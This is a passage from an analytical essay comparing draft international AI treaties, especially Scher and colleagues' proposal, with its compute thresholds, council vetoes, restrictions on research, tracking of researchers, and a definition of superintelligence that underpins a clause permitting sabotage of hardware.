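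The proposal uses compute as a first filter, as the EU's AI Act does, but lets the institutes choose the threshold, decide how to count compute and add other measures. The definition therefore depends on what counts as "unacceptable risk". The proposal acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make tests of models valid, reliable and comprehensive, and it quotes the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. An American and a Chinese institute could disagree about the same model, and the proposal has no voting rule to settle the matter. China also had no single official institute when the proposal was written, only five organisations that together did similar work.

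### Who could change the limits, and how fast

An adjustment to the ozone treaty takes about a year from proposal to effect. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls by a factor of three each year, an AI limit revised on the same schedule would be about three times too high when it took effect.

Scher and colleagues therefore allow much faster changes. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general of the technical body could immediately lower a FLOP threshold, reduce the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or widen the restrictions on research. Each change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

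The other drafts rely on reviews to keep the threshold current. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds as a first filter, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months. Al Ramiah's group would assign the reviews to a panel of experts, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty assigns them to the safety institutes without setting a timetable.

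Under the ozone treaty, a country can refuse controls on a new gas by not ratifying the amendment. The draft by Scher's group doesn't give countries this option. The technical body could extend the treaty to new kinds of research, subject only to the veto of the two council members. A formal amendment would take effect once the council agreed, without ratification by any other country. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. A country that objected could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

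The authors defend this concentration of power by arguing that fewer decision-makers can respond more quickly. That is true for an emergency change, but the vetoes could also keep an outdated limit in place. Suppose China blocked every reduction for two years while training methods became three times as efficient each year. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP could then achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, and the limit would have lost most of its safety margin.

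### Controlling research

To address rising efficiency, the draft would restrict the research that causes it. Article VIII covers research into better ways of training general-purpose AI if they would "significantly increase" its capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs. It also covers research into spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites and into improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it.

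Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a compute limit cannot last without them. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the clusters that inspectors need to watch shrink to a third of their size each year. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the treaty's limits would never apply to it.

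This argument is strong. Barnett, one of the draft's authors, reaches the same conclusion in his own paper, where he expects governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. But an inspector cannot measure how much an idea will "significantly increase" a model's capabilities in the way they can count the operations in a training run.

The transformer shows how hard it would be to separate permitted from prohibited research. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation, and the draft permits research on specific applications as long as it does not advance general abilities. An official reading their paper when it came out would have had little reason to prohibit the work. A small experiment might not have settled the matter, because, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Other advances may come from outside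 AI. A faster way to multiply matrices would make training cheaper, but it would also help engineers and weather forecasters. The technical body could answer researchers' questions and redraw the boundary as it learned more. Scientists would then depend on its latest ruling, because they could not determine from the treaty's text whether a project was legal.

The restrictions would also limit what scientists can say and teach. The draft's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. American courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Far fewer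 people worked on bomb design than now work with AI. One online course in machine learning has had about 4.8 million students, and the draft could make it illegal to teach a later version if it included a prohibited method.

A more encouraging precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes. The guidelines were specific enough that researchers could tell whether they were doing one of these experiments, but the AI draft would have to describe ideas that nobody has had yet.

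The draft suggests verifying compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. A government could plausibly track a group that size. But they concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. He also warns that tracking people would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves, and they already do a growing share of it at the leading companies.

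Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could therefore also compare a run's code with the list, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done restricted research. This comparison would replace part of an unworkable question about knowledge. It would not detect a discovery that someone kept secret, used only in small runs or took to a country outside the treaty.

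### The definition of superintelligence

Article VIII applies only to research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or undermine verification, so its scope depends partly on what superintelligence means. The draft's introduction describes it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but Article II legally defines it as an AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

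The legal definition is tied directly to harm, but nobody could measure whether a system meets it. No safe experiment could prove that an AI was able to destroy humanity, and failed attempts in a test would not prove that it was unable to. An unchanged system could also stop meeting the definition as the world around it changed. For example, a system that could succeed by designing a virus might no longer qualify once every laboratory screened its DNA orders and governments had stockpiled vaccines.

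The draft avoids having to apply this definition to most training runs by presuming that a developer who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. An inspector would need to prove only that a run had used more than 10^24 FLOP, for example, and would not have to decide what the finished model could do. The same article defines AI broadly, covering systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, because a treaty limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI. The draft acknowledges that this definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

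The presumption matters most in Article XII, which allows a country to sabotage, seize or bomb another country's AI hardware as a last resort. It must have credible evidence that the other country is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Because of the presumption, evidence of an unauthorised run at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP could meet that condition, although the action would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are off by as much as 30 per cent. With that margin, a run reported at 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.1 × 10^24, and two governments with the same records could disagree about whether the treaty permitted an attack.
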